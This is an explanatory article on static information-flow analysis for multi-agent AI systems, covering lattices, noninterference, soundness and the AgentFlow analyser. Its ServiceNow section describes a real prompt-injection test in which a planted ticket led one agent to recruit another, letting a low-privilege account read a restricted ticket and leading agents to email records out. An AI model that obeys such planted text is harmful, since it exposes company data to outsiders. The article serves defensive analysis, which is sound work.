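# Static analysis of information flow in multi-agent AI systems: possible flows and confirmed flows

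## Agents, channels and the question of who can affect whom

Static analysis of information flow in a multi-agent AI system examines the system's code and configuration, before anyone runs it, to find which agents could pass information to one another or change one another's behaviour. It combines the static analysis programmers use to find faults in ordinary software without executing it with the study of how secrets move through computer systems, which security researchers have pursued since the 1970s. Agents built on language models complicate both, because most of what passes between them is ordinary text, and an agent may treat a sentence it receives as a fact to use or an order to follow.

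Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warned in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers test AI systems in isolation even though those systems will soon interact. They list network effects as one risk factor, meaning that a minor change in the agents or in the connections between them can dramatically change the behaviour of the whole group. Some firms already run agents in large numbers. ServiceNow, which sells workflow software and AI agents to large organisations, polled UK security leaders in 2026. About half the firms ran between 100 and 999 agents, and 38% ran 1,000 or more, according to ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*. Three-quarters of respondents claimed a complete map of what their agents could reach, but only 53% had a full record of the agents themselves, so at least a fifth claimed a complete map without having a full record. ServiceNow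 sells tools for this problem, so its figures deserve some caution.

### Agents, tools, handoffs and shared memory

An agent is a program in which a language model reads a context, decides what to do next, and acts through tools or messages. The context is all the text the model is given at each step, including its standing instructions (the prompt), the conversation so far, and any tool results. A tool is ordinary code that the model can call to do something, such as search the web or send an email. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines an agent more briefly as a language model using tools in a loop. The model calls a tool, the surrounding code runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model then decides what to do next from the longer context. A tool's result can therefore affect every later step.

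Developers divide work among several agents so that each has a narrower job and its own tools and context. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent plans the research and starts subagents, which search in parallel and report back. It beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test, though multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as much text as ordinary chat. Anthropic also found that small changes to the lead agent could change the subagents' behaviour in ways its engineers did not predict.

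Orchestration determines which agent acts next and what it receives. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* describes two common patterns. In a handoff, control of the conversation moves to a specialist, as when a triage agent passes a customer to a refund agent. In the other pattern, a manager agent stays in charge, calls the specialist as a tool, and writes the final answer itself. The choice affects how much information passes between agents. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the receiving agent sees the entire previous conversation unless the developer adds a filter. Without one, the refund agent sees everything the customer typed to the triage agent, whether or not it is relevant to the refund.

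Agents can also affect one another through a shared store, without any message or handoff. Many systems have such a store, sometimes called a blackboard, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a data structure that all agents can read from and write to. In practice it may be a database or a structured document. One agent can write a note there that another reads an hour later, even if neither has any record of the other. The idea is much older than language models, and *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) cites a version from 1980.

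### Channels, flows, sources and sinks

A channel is anything through which one agent's output can reach another: a message, a handoff, a shared store or a shared service. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026), a study of which channels most need guarding, uses the word more narrowly, for a directed link along which one agent sends another a message. That definition suits the study's purpose, but it excludes shared stores such as a blackboard.

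Information flows from one part of a system to another when changing the information held by the first would change what the second does. Suppose an agent reads a complaint and routes it to a senior colleague's queue because the customer sounds angry. Even if the routing decision repeats none of the complaint's words, information has flowed, because a calmer complaint would have gone elsewhere. Such a flow is harder to spot than a copied sentence.

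Most flows in a working system are harmless, and most serve the system's purpose. An analyst therefore identifies sources, where sensitive or untrusted information enters, and sinks, where its arrival would matter. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that keep information from one query to the next, separates two concerns from classical computer security. Confidentiality fails when sensitive data reaches a destination that isn't authorized to receive it. Integrity fails when untrustworthy data influences an action that requires trustworthy input. The same channel can raise both concerns, and a system can handle one well and the other poorly.

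Ordinary permissions determine only part of who can affect whom. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes access control as a gate that either allows or denies an agent the use of a resource. A gate on the customer database controls who may open it, but not where the data goes afterwards, which agents it passes through, or whose request started the process.

### Four agents at a support desk

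A small invented system is enough to show the difficulty. A company answers customer queries with four agents, whose permitted connections are these:

| Agent | Job | May transfer work to | Shared notes store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Reads support tickets from outside | Planner | Writes |
| Planner | Routes work | Records, Mailer | No access |
| Records | Queries the customer database | Planner | Reads and writes |
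| Mailer | Sends email outside the company | Nobody | Reads |

In a typical case, a customer writes that a parcel has not arrived. Intake summarises the ticket for Planner and leaves a note that this is the customer's second complaint. Planner asks Records about the order. Records looks it up, tells Planner that the parcel is stuck at a depot, and adds a line to the notes. Planner then passes the job to Mailer, which reads the notes for background and sends a reply.

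Two questions are worth answering before this system goes live. The first, about integrity, is whether a ticket's text can influence an outgoing email. The source is the ticket, which anyone can write, and the sink is the email, including the choice of recipient. The second, about confidentiality, is whether a customer record can leave by email. Here the source is the database and the sink is the same email.

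A yes to either question is not in itself a cause for alarm. The reply should depend on the ticket it answers, and customers may be told about their own orders. It is a problem if a ticket's author can choose where an email goes, or if the email contains somebody else's record. A description that lists only agents and connections can show where someone has to look, but it cannot separate the wanted cases from the unwanted ones.

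Static analysis can also reveal paths that the list of permitted transfers leaves out. Intake and Records may not transfer work to Mailer, but both write to the notes store, which Mailer reads, so text can reach Mailer without passing through Planner. Someone who reads only the permitted transfers will conclude that text from outside must pass through Planner before it reaches the outgoing mail, and may put all the checks there.

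This mistake is easy to make even with a formal description of the system. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines an agent system as *S* = (*A*, *E*, *C*, Ω), where *A* is the set of agents, *E* is the environment they share, *C* is the communication topology (who may exchange messages with whom) and Ω is the orchestration policy. For the support desk, *A* has four members and *C* holds the four transfers. The notes store most naturally belongs in *E*, along with the ticket queue and the database. An analysis of who can affect whom would therefore miss the store if it covered only *C*.

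### Reading the code and watching the run

There are two ways to investigate the steering and leak questions. Static analysis examines the code and configuration without running the system. Dynamic analysis examines what happens when the system runs, using either a new run or the logs of past ones.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) illustrate *AgentFlow*, a static analyser for agent programs, with a two-agent example. A research agent can search the web and hand over to an operations agent, which can send email once an approval step has passed. Both agents share a stored session. All of this is visible in the source code, but the text that the models produce at run time determines whether, on a given request, the research agent searches or hands over and whether an email goes out. The analyser therefore includes every behaviour that the program's structure permits, which is an over-approximation,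 so the flows it finds are possible flows.

Dynamic analysis can examine a program's actual behaviour, with little or no uncertainty about which path the program took (Ernst, *Static and dynamic analysis*, 2003). Its weakness is that the results may not hold for the next run, and testing can reveal errors but cannot prove that a program has none. Ernst was writing about conventional software. The weakness is worse with agents, which Anthropic reports behave differently from one run to the next even with identical prompts. Suppose that a planted ticket steers Mailer in one run out of 200, and that runs are independent. A team that tries that ticket 100 times has about a 61% chance (0.995 to the power of 100) of never seeing it happen. A confirmed flow is one that shows up in at least one actual run, and how much it establishes depends on the kind of evidence behind it.

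Static analysis typically errs by flagging flows that never occur, though it can also miss flows through channels the analyst didn't model. Dynamic analysis tends to miss flows that are rare or that occur only on inputs nobody thought to try.

The harm from a missed flow depends on what it carries, which at the support desk could be a stranger's address and order history. False alarms each do less harm but are more common. Someone has to investigate each one, and if the company blocks every flagged flow, it may block the work too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that an agent may have good reason to follow outside documentation or release selected sensitive information, and that conservative restrictions can stop it from doing so. Cutting Mailer off from everything a ticket has touched would prevent tickets from steering it, but would also prevent the company from answering its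 customers. Guarding every channel with a detector is less restrictive, but Li and colleagues point out that detectors add computation and delay and raise false alarms of their own.

The tolerable number of false alarms depends partly on the people reading the results. Ernst thought that people cope well with partly wrong information as long as enough of the rest is valuable. He also argued that using static analysis and dynamic analysis in sequence is more powerful than using either alone. For agent systems, the natural order is to list the possible flows first, then use the limited number of test runs to check the ones that matter.

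### The ServiceNow case

ServiceNow's Now Assist is a commercial set of AI agents that work on support tickets and other company records. In 2025 Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the security firm AppOmni, tested what its agents could get one another to do. No customer data leaked in the experiment.

Costello used one agent that summarises tickets and another that can read and change records. From an account with very limited rights, he filed a ticket containing planted instructions (prompt injection). When an administrator's request set the first agent to work on that ticket, the first agent called the second, and the limited account could then read the contents of a ticket it had no right to read. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on the whole time. In further tests, agents emailed the contents of records out, and AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break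 In The Real World* describes this version. Costello had confirmed both support-desk flows, since a ticket's text steered the agents' actions and a record left by email. His tests do not show how often such an attempt would succeed.

No developer had to link the two agents. According to AppOmni, agents deployed to the same place by default joined one team and could discover each other, often without the customer realising it. The possible flow therefore existed in the configuration before anyone planted a ticket, and checking which agents could call on which others could have revealed it. Checking permissions would have been less useful, because the agents ran with the rights of the administrator who had started the work, which entitled the second agent to open the restricted ticket.

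ServiceNow responded to the finding by saying that the system worked as intended. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the company updated its documentation to state the risks more clearly. ServiceNow also emailed its customers, according to AdExchanger, which later found the feature still on by default. Costello wanted customers to have to opt in. He thought the only real fix was to put a human in the loop, though he granted that this would undercut the automation people were buying. AppOmni has an interest in the finding because it sells a product that monitors such behaviour, but ServiceNow did not dispute what the agents had done.

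ServiceNow was right that its design permits this flow. The product is meant to let agents find and recruit one another, and the flow that Costello exploited also lets a ticket agent get help with a legitimate request. But a customer has to know that the flow exists before deciding whether it wants a path from tickets open to outsiders to an administrator's rights.

ServiceNow has since moved some way towards showing customers such connections. At a press briefing in April 2026, it demonstrated a graph of access rights that alerted an administrator to a prompt injection and showed which systems the injection could affect (TechTarget, *ServiceNow reintroduces itself as an AI 'security company'*). In October the company announced AI Passport, which Help Net Security's *ServiceNow gives AI agents a passport* (2026) describes as a signed credential that sets out what an agent may do at each point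 in a workflow, with narrower authority each time one agent delegates to another. Such limits could have kept a ticket-summarising agent from using an administrator's access. They would do less for the support desk's Mailer, because its job is to send email and its credential would be valid no matter whose text had shaped the message.

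## Possible flows and why an analysis must over-approximate

Costello's experiment on ServiceNow's agents confirmed a flow that the configuration already permitted. Most permitted flows are never tested this way, so readers of a static analysis need to know how the flows it reports relate to the flows that can happen.

### Real flows and flagged flows

Let *R* be the set of real flows. A source-sink pair belongs to *R* if the system has two possible executions that differ at the sink solely because the information at the source differs. Let *F* be the set of pairs that an analysis flags. An analyser can compute *F* before the system runs, but nobody can list *R* for a sizeable system, because *R* depends on every input the system could receive. The standard terms describe how the two sets overlap.

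| Term | Relation between the sets |
|---|---|
| Over-approximation | *R* ⊆ *F*: every real flow is on the list |
| Under-approximation | *F* ⊆ *R*: every flow on the list is real |
| Precision | Size of *R* ∩ *F* divided by size of *F* |
| Recall | Size of *R* ∩ *F* divided by size of *R* |

An analysis is sound if its design guarantees an over-approximation, and its recall is then 100%. An under-approximation has a precision of 100%.

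The support desk's four agents form 12 ordered pairs. Seven of them can carry information through the permitted transfers and the notes store: Intake can affect the other three agents, Planner and Records can affect each other and Mailer, and Mailer can affect none of the others. Suppose only five of the seven flows are real. An analysis that flags all seven has a recall of 100% and a precision of 71%. One that flags all 12 pairs is just as sound, but its precision is 42% and the company learns nothing from it. If a tester has confirmed three of the real flows, those three are an under-approximation with a precision of 100% and a recall of 60%.

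Real tools often err in both directions. Møller, in *Systematic Approaches for Increasing Soundness and Precision of Static Analyzers*, draws two overlapping regions, one for the states a program can reach and one for the states an analysis computes. The analysis is imprecise where it includes states the program cannot reach, and unsound where it misses states the program can reach.

The word "sound" causes confusion because it means different things in dynamic and static analysis. Smaragdakis (2016) notes that a sound dynamic analysis typically warns only of true bugs, whereas a sound static analysis catches all of them. Xie, Naik and colleagues, in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, narrow the static sense to detecting every error *of a certain class*. A tool can therefore be sound for flows through messages even if it misses other flows.

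### Why no analysis can be exact

An ideal analysis would flag every real flow and nothing else, but no program can do this for all programs. To see why, take any program *Q* that doesn't handle secrets, and build a new program that runs *Q* and then copies a secret into a public file. The new program leaks if and only if *Q* stops. An exact flow checker could therefore decide whether any such *Q* stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do. Denning and Denning (1977) used an argument of this kind in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* to show that exact checking is impossible.

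Henry Rice generalised the point in 1953. Rice's theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property depends on what a program computes rather than how it is written. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

The theorem rules out a procedure that always stops and is always right, but it still allows exact answers about particular programs. In general, a leak is easier to confirm than to rule out. For an ordinary deterministic program, trying pairs of inputs and giving each run more and more time will eventually find two runs that expose a leak, if such runs exist. If none exist, the search may go on forever without showing that it is safe to stop. Ernst described this limit of testing.

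Rice's theorem does not apply to a language model taken alone, because a model with a limited context has a finite number of possible inputs. But there are far too many to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments and room for 100,000 of them, there are 10 to the power of 500,000 ways to fill the context. The theorem still applies to the ordinary code around the model, which can loop and store data without any fixed limit.

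Since the analysis can't be exact, its designer has to decide which way it will err. Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out the general theory of how to do this in the late 1970s and called it abstract interpretation. The analysis replaces actual values with coarser descriptions and computes with those. For example, it might keep only the sign of each number. Multiplication then loses no information about the sign, because a positive number times a negative number is always negative. But adding a positive number to a negative one could give any sign, so the result has to be "any".

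The rule behind that answer is that a description must cover every value the real operation could produce. Write *γ*(*a*) for the set of real values that a description *a* covers, and *f*# for the analysis's version of an operation *f*. The rule is then

*f*(*γ*(*a*)) ⊆ *γ*(*f*#(*a*)).

If every step obeys it, so does the whole program, and all the errors are errors of including too much.

These errors can build up even when each step is as precise as possible. Suppose a program sets *y* to *x* and then *z* to *x* − *y*, where *x* lies between 0 and 1. *z* is always 0, but an analysis that keeps only a range for each variable gives *z* a range of −1 to 1, because the ranges do not record that *x* and *y* are equal.

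A designer can also choose the opposite rule and let a description cover only values the program can definitely produce. Testing works this way, according to *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness*.

### Denning's lattice and the join rule

For information flow, the coarse description is a label. Dorothy Denning gave the standard account in 1976. In the scheme set out by Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, every file, variable or other container has a label, and a relation → fixes where information may go, so that *A* → *B* means that information labelled *A* may flow into a container labelled *B*. An operation ⊕, the join, gives the label of anything computed from two inputs. If a program computes a value from inputs labelled *A*₁ to *A*ₙ and stores it in a container labelled *B*, the step is secure only if

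*A*₁ ⊕ *A*₂ ⊕ … ⊕ *A*ₙ → *B*.

Denning derived the properties of → and ⊕ by requiring the rules to be consistent. If information may go from *A* to *B* and from *B* to *C*, it must be allowed to go from *A* to *C*, since two permitted steps would take it there anyway. Each input must also be allowed to flow to the join. Otherwise a policy might permit *c* := *a* + *b* and forbid *c* := *a*, and anyone could evade the ban by running the permitted statement with *b* = 0. The join must be the least restrictive label with this property, so that the combined value may go wherever both inputs could have gone separately. A finite set of labels that meets these conditions and includes a least restrictive label for constants forms a lattice, an ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound.

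One of Denning's examples uses sets as labels, for a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. The support desk can likewise label each piece of text with the set of sources it depends on. The join is then the union of the sets. When Planner asks Records about the late parcel, the question depends on the ticket, and the answer depends on both the ticket and the database, so the answer's label is {ticket} ⊕ {database} = {ticket, database}. Mailer's email draws on that answer, so it has the same label. The company can therefore answer "possibly" to both of its questions by computing a few set unions, without running an agent.

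For integrity, the order of the labels is reversed. Untrusted text is the restricted kind, and a mixture of trusted and untrusted text counts as untrusted.

As data passes from one step to the next, a join can only keep its label the same or make it more restrictive. Over time, most of a system may carry the most restrictive label, a problem known as label creep. Denning also assumed that the join depends only on the labels of the inputs, not on what the program does with the inputs, so adding two numbers, comparing them and discarding one of them all give the same label. This assumption makes checking fast enough for a compiler, but it also causes false alarms.

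### Three short programs

`secret` is labeled High and `public` is labeled Low. Information may flow from Low to High but not from High to Low. In the second program, `secret` is either 0 or 1.

| Program | Flagged? | Real flow? |
|---|---|---|
| `public := secret` | Yes | Yes |
| `public := 0; if secret = 1 then public := 1` | Yes | Yes |
| `public := secret * 0` | Yes | No |

The direct copy is an explicit flow. High may not flow to Low, so the check fails.

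The program with the branch never copies the secret, yet `public` always ends up equal to it. Denning calls this an implicit flow, because the secret determines which statements run. The routing of the angry customer's complaint was also an implicit flow. In the program, the flow occurs even when the secret is 0 and the assignment is skipped, since an observer who finds that `public` is still 0 learns that the condition was false. To catch such flows, the Dennings' checker requires that the tested value's label be allowed to flow to every variable that either branch could change.

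Rejecting the multiplication is a false alarm, because `public` is 0 whatever the secret is. The checker rejects the program because the constant 0 has the label Low and the product has the label High ⊕ Low = High. A designer could add a special rule for multiplying by zero, but the checker would still reject `secret - secret`. The Dennings give the example `if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z`, in which the final assignment can never run. By Rice's theorem, no list of special rules will remove every false alarm without making the checker miss some real flow.

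The analysis can raise the same kind of false alarm in an agent system. If Mailer reads the shared notes but always sends the sentence "We have received your ticket", the analysis flags a path from every note to the outgoing mail, even though none of the notes affects it.

Denning and Denning proved that their checker certifies a program only if the program is secure. The multiplication shows that the converse fails.

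### Noninterference and pairs of runs

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave security a definition in 1982 that does not mention labels on intermediate data at all. Their property, noninterference, holds if changing the protected inputs changes nothing that an observer can see. For a deterministic program *P*, write *s* ≈ *t* when two states agree on everything visible to the observer, and *P*(*s*) for the state in which the program ends if it starts from *s*. Noninterference then requires that

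for all *s* and *t*, if *s* ≈ *t*, then *P*(*s*) ≈ *P*(*t*).

The copy fails the test because secrets of 3 and 7 produce public values of 3 and 7. The branch also fails, but the multiplication passes. In 1996, Dennis Volpano, Geoffrey Smith and Cynthia Irvine proved, for a simple programming language, that any program that passes a suitable set of label rules satisfies noninterference.

The definition of noninterference compares two runs, while most properties that people check in logs concern one run at a time. For example, a single log can refute the statement "No email goes to an address outside the company." Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider coined the term "hyperproperties" for statements about how runs relate to one another.

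Suppose a log records that the program with the branch ended with `public` equal to 0. The one-line program `public := 0` would end the same way, and it has no flow. The log fits both programs, so it neither proves nor refutes noninterference. Running the branch program again with the other secret would give a different result, and that one pair of runs would be enough to refute noninterference. Proving noninterference by testing would require checking every pair.

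This affects even careful monitoring. A run-time monitor can attach labels to data as a program executes, but it sees only the statements that run. Denning gives an example due to the computer scientist J. S. Fenton, in which *a* is secret and *b* and *c* start out false and public:

`if not a then c := true; if not c then b := true`

If *a* is true, the first assignment does not run, so *c* stays false and keeps its public label. The second assignment then runs, on a condition that appears public, and sets *b* to true. If *a* is false, *c* becomes true and secret, the second assignment does not run, and *b* stays false and public. Either way, *b* ends up equal to the secret but labeled public. Denning's remedy was to have the compiler work out statically what the skipped branch could have changed and insert an instruction to raise the label.

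People do draw conclusions from single logs, often correctly. If an email from the support desk contains a stranger's full order number, the company will rightly treat it as a leak. But the company is assuming that the number would not have appeared in a second run, which nobody observed, where the database held a different one. That assumption is safe for a long order number but much less safe for a sentence such as "your parcel is delayed".

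Agents vary from run to run, so the natural form of noninterference for them compares probabilities. It requires that Pr(*o* | *s*) = Pr(*o* | *t*) for every output *o* that the observer could see, whenever *s* ≈ *t*. One pair of runs with different outputs is no longer enough to refute it, because the outputs may differ by chance.

### What follows when the analysis flags nothing

Suppose an analyser that is provably sound examines the support desk after a redesign and flags no path from the customer database to outgoing email. The company would like to conclude that no such flow exists. The argument runs as follows:

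1. The analysis flags every flow that its model of the system permits.
2. It has flagged no flow from the database to outgoing email.
3. So the model permits no such flow.
4. The model contains every channel through which the deployed system can carry information.
5. So the deployed system has no such flow.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. A proof of soundness supports step 1, provided the software implements the proven method correctly. The company can check step 2 by reading the results, provided it analysed the configuration it will deploy. Soundness does not support step 4, which is a claim about the world.

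The original description of the support desk omits customers' replies to emails, which arrive as new tickets that Intake reads. Under that description, Mailer can affect no other agent, and the analysis flags seven pairs. Once the model includes replies, all four agents lie on a loop, and the number of flagged pairs rises to 12. The first analysis was correct for its model, but it missed five pairs because the model was incomplete.

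Denning and Denning found a similar gap in their own checker. One of their programs keeps adding a secret number to a total and writes a public count after each addition. Every assignment obeys the label rules, but the total eventually exceeds the largest number the machine can hold, and the resulting error stops the program. Dividing that largest number by the last public count gives the approximate secret, so a limit of 1,000,000 and a final count of 1,000 reveal a secret of about 1,000. To close the gap, they disabled such errors unless the program declares how it handles them, so that the checker can examine the handling too.

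They also described a process that reveals a number by locking that many files, which an observer can count. Giving the locks their own labels adds this channel to the model. They excluded covert channels such as running time, power consumption and electromagnetic radiation. An analyst can often close a gap in the model by adding the missing channel, but only if someone has thought of it.

A clean result is still useful if the company claims only what the analysis showed, which is that data from the database cannot reach outgoing email through transfers or the notes store. Noninterference is relative in the same way, because its definition depends on what the observer can see. For instance, the formula above compares only final states, so it ignores how long a program took to reach them.

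### The case for reporting only real faults

Many engineers prefer a short list of real faults to a complete list that includes false alarms. *U-Turn* (2025), a paper on proving that bugs exist, observes that industrial code is rarely right at the first attempt and that industry often prefers methods such as testing because they avoid false positives. Peter O'Hearn's incorrectness logic gave this preference a logical foundation. In the abstract of his 2020 paper, which Bruni and Gori (2024) reproduce in their lecture slides, he says that even programmers who want correctness may spend most of their time reasoning about incorrectness.

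O'Hearn's incorrectness logic reverses Tony Hoare's older logic. In Hoare's logic, {*P*} *c* {*Q*} means that if the program *c* starts in a state satisfying *P* and finishes, it finishes in a state satisfying *Q*. In O'Hearn's, [*P*] *c* [*Q*] means that for every state satisfying *Q*, some run from a state satisfying *P* ends there. Suppose a program sets *x* to 0 or 1 at random. Hoare's logic allows the conclusion *x* ≥ 0, which covers both results along with many that never occur. Incorrectness logic allows the conclusion *x* = 1, which omits 0 but includes only a result that can occur, so if *x* = 1 is a fault, the program can produce it.

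Tools built on this approach have found many bugs. *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues, 2022) reports that the analyser Pulse-X found real bugs in large programs, including 15 new ones. The keynote slides *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale* describe RacerD, a Facebook tool for finding places where two parts of a program use the same data at the same time without coordination. Its designers wanted reports that developers would act on and saw no need to find every fault. The slides report that more than 2,500 problems were found and fixed. They also record no reports of missed faults from a year of use, apart from three bugs in the tool itself, but people could easily have overlooked faults that the tool missed.

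RacerD's guarantee of no false alarms is also relative to a model in which, among other things, any condition in the program can be true or false. In that model, the Dennings' impossible assignment, which requires *x* to be both zero and not zero, would count as reachable.

Leaks needed a separate logic because earlier versions of incorrectness logic reasoned about one run at a time. *An Under-Approximate Relational Logic* (2020) presented the first that covers pairs of runs. *Compositional Vulnerability Detection with Insecurity Separation Logic* (Murray, Yan and Ernst, 2021) extended the idea to programs that interact with users, and illustrated it with a sealed-bid auction program that writes to a log only when a new bid beats the current highest. Writing takes time, so a bidder can infer from the delay whether a bid is winning. The paper's theorem guarantees that for each leak the logic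 derives, there are two runs whose inputs look the same to an attacker but in which the attacker observes something different.

A result of this kind is stronger than a possible flow, but it becomes a confirmed flow only when someone carries out the runs. Such results are hard to obtain for agents. Murray and colleagues reason about programs in a small C-like language where each statement has an exact meaning, but there are no comparable rules for deriving what a language model will output when given a planted ticket. The practical way to report only real flows through a model is therefore to run the system.

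The argument for under-approximate bug-finding tools is persuasive for a team that has more faults than time to fix them. But a company that wants to know whether a customer's record can leave by email can't rely on an empty list from such a tool, because the tool may have missed any number of leaks.

### Soundiness

Most working tools fall between these positions. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a 2015 manifesto in Communications of the ACM, stated that every realistic whole-program analysis tool its signatories knew of deliberately made unsound choices. Such tools over-approximate most features of a programming language and ignore a few that are especially hard to analyse. The standard example is JavaScript's `eval`, which runs a piece of text as code. A sound analysis would have to assume that the text could do anything, and including all those possible behaviours would make the tool imprecise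 and slow. Many tools therefore assume that `eval` does nothing unless they can determine the text in advance.

The manifesto calls such analyses "soundy" and recommends that their makers state which features they ignore and measure the effect. Its signatories point out that calling an analysis sound except for `eval` is no use if nearly every large program uses `eval`. They recommend, among other checks, comparing the results with the behaviour of running programs. Ten years later, Samhi's talk *The Pursuit of Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2025) still reported a "high degree of unsoundness" in the methods used to vet Android apps.

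Agents that find one another at run time, as ServiceNow's did, pose the same problem for an analyser as `eval`. An analyser that assumes every agent can call every other flags almost everything, while one that counts only the connections a developer wrote down misses the one Costello used. Either approach can be defensible, as long as the people who rely on the results know which one the tool uses. For the support desk, an honest statement of scope would be that the analysis covers all transfers between agents and all uses of the notes store, but not customers' replies or the timing of emails.

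## Building a graph of possible flows from an agent program

Unlike the support desk example, real systems rarely come with a table of permitted transfers, so an analyst usually has to recover the connections from the source code. AgentFlow, which Wang and colleagues described in July 2026, does this for Python programs built with any of five agent frameworks. Frameworks such as LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK are libraries of ready-made parts for building agents.

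Frameworks save developers work but make ordinary static analysis harder. In conventional code, one function usually affects another by calling it, and the call appears in the program's text. In an agent program, the developer might write `handoffs=[handoff(agent=ops_agent)]` in the definition of a research agent. This allows the research agent to hand the conversation to the operations agent, but the code that carries out the transfer is inside the framework. An ordinary analyser treats the line as just a list passed to a constructor. An analyser for agent programs therefore needs a description of what each framework does with developers' code.

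### From source code to facts

AgentFlow starts by recognising framework constructs, which are pieces of code with a special meaning to a framework. Its catalogue covers 143 of them, ranging from 15 for CrewAI to 48 for OpenAI's SDK. For example, the line `@function_tool` above a function turns that function into a tool that a model can call. Some constructs do two things, such as LangGraph's `Command(update=..., goto=...)`, which changes the shared state and chooses the next step.

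AgentFlow then resolves aliases, meaning it works out which names refer to the same object. In Wang and colleagues' two-agent example, the operations agent's definition contains `tools=[send_email]`. AgentFlow traces `send_email` back to the line that defines it, which sets up a remote email tool and requires approval for every call.

Alias resolution is especially important for shared stores. Suppose the support desk's code calls the notes store `notes` where Intake writes to it and `background` where Mailer reads from it. An analyser that failed to connect the two names would record two separate stores and miss the flow from Intake to Mailer, and the company would get no warning of the omission.

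Finally, AgentFlow records what it has found as short facts in a common format. For the support desk, they would include these:

| Kind of fact | Examples |
|---|---|
| Entities | Intake is an agent; the notes store is a memory store; "send email" is a tool |
| Bindings | Mailer has the "send email" tool; Intake has the notes store |
| Control flow | Intake may transfer to Planner; Mailer may call "send email" |
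| Data flow | Intake may write to the notes; Mailer may read them; Mailer supplies the arguments of "send email" |

After this point, the analysis is the same for every framework.

### Three graphs over the same parts

AgentFlow assembles the facts into an agent dependency graph. Its nodes are agents, prompts, models, tools, memory stores and control policies such as approval steps. Three sets of edges connect the nodes, and each set forms its own graph.

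The component graph uses undirected edges to show which parts of a program belong together, such as an agent and its tools. It can serve as an inventory of the program, which the security industry calls a bill of materials. On a sample of 100 programs, an existing inventory tool, Trusera AI-BOM, listed 3,615 items but no connections between them. AgentFlow listed 2,295 items and 1,008 connections. Trusera's longer list would be less useful for finding out which agents can affect one another.

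The control-flow graph shows where execution may go next. Each transition has the form (*a*, *g*, *t*), meaning that agent *a* may pass control to another agent or tool *t*, subject to policy *g* if there is one. Without a policy, the transition becomes a single edge, *a* → *t*. With a policy, it becomes two edges, *a* → *g* → *t*. For example, an approval step for the email tool appears as a node between the agent and the tool.

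The data-flow graph shows where information may go. It has six kinds of edges:

- from a prompt to the agent that receives it;
- from an agent to a tool, for the arguments of a call;
- from a tool back to the agent, for the result;
- from one agent to another, for messages and handoffs;
- from an agent to a store, for writes;
- from a store to an agent, for reads.

If agent *a*₁ may write to store *s*, the contents of *s* may depend on *a*₁, so the graph has an edge *a*₁ → *s*. If agent *a*₂ may read *s*, what *a*₂ does may depend on those contents, so the graph also has an edge *s* → *a*₂. Together, these edges form the path *a*₁ → *s* → *a*₂, even if the two agents never appear together in the code.

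This rule over-approximates because the edges don't record when a read or write happens or which entry it touches. The path exists even if *a*₂ always reads before *a*₁ writes, or only reads entries that *a*₁ never changes. Ignoring order causes few false alarms when a store persists across jobs. At the support desk, a note that Intake adds too late for one email will still be there when Mailer writes the next email. Ignoring which entry an agent reads is more likely to cause false alarms, for instance if Mailer only opens notes on the customer it is writing to.

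### The support desk as a graph

The support desk's data-flow graph has four edges between agents, one for each permitted transfer. The notes store adds two write edges, from Intake and Records, and two read edges, to Records and Mailer. To list the possible flows, an analyser starts at each agent in turn, follows the edges in their direction, and notes every other agent it can reach. The table shows the results for the transfers alone and for a graph that includes the notes store but leaves out Planner.

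| Starting agent | Agents reached through transfers alone | Agents reached with the notes store but without Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Planner, Records, Mailer | Records, Mailer |
| Planner | Records, Mailer | (left out) |
| Records | Planner, Mailer | Mailer |
| Mailer | None | None |

The transfers alone account for all seven possible flows among the 12 ordered pairs of agents, and adding the notes store to the graph creates no more. A tool that reported only which agents can affect which others would therefore produce the same list with or without the store.

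The store increases the number of routes from Intake to Mailer that visit no node twice from one (Intake → Planner → Mailer) to four. One of the new routes, Intake → notes → Mailer, avoids Planner. Every permitted transfer begins or ends at Planner, so removing Planner would cut off every flow if transfers were the only channels, but with the store in the graph, three flows remain.

A prompt-injection filter in Planner would therefore miss anything Intake writes to the notes. A list of pairs is not enough to show this, so the company has to query the analyser for paths, or for the flows that remain after removing a node.

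### From a prompt to a tool

Wang and colleagues use the graph to look for prompt-to-tool risks, in which text from a prompt can influence what a sensitive tool does. Write *x* ⇝data *y* if a chain of data-flow edges leads from *x* to *y*, and *x* ⇝ctrl *y* for a chain of control-flow edges. Let Src be the prompts that the analyst treats as sources, Snk the sensitive tools, and *E*arg the edges from agents to the tools whose arguments they supply. For a program *P*, the query returns

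P2T(*P*) = {(*p*, *a*, *c*) : *p* ∈ Src, *c* ∈ Snk, *p* ⇝data *a*, *a* ⇝ctrl *c*, (*a*, *c*) ∈ *E*arg}.

AgentFlow reports a prompt, an agent and a tool together if text from the prompt can reach the agent, execution can reach the tool from the agent, and the agent supplies the tool's arguments. The text may pass through any number of other agents and stores on the way.

At the support desk, the ticket enters through Intake's prompt and the email tool belongs to Mailer. The query returns (Intake's prompt, Mailer, "send email") but not (Intake's prompt, Intake, "send email"). Execution can get from Intake to the email tool through Planner and Mailer, but Mailer fills in the recipient and the text. The condition on arguments therefore lets the analyst identify the agent whose call needs checking.

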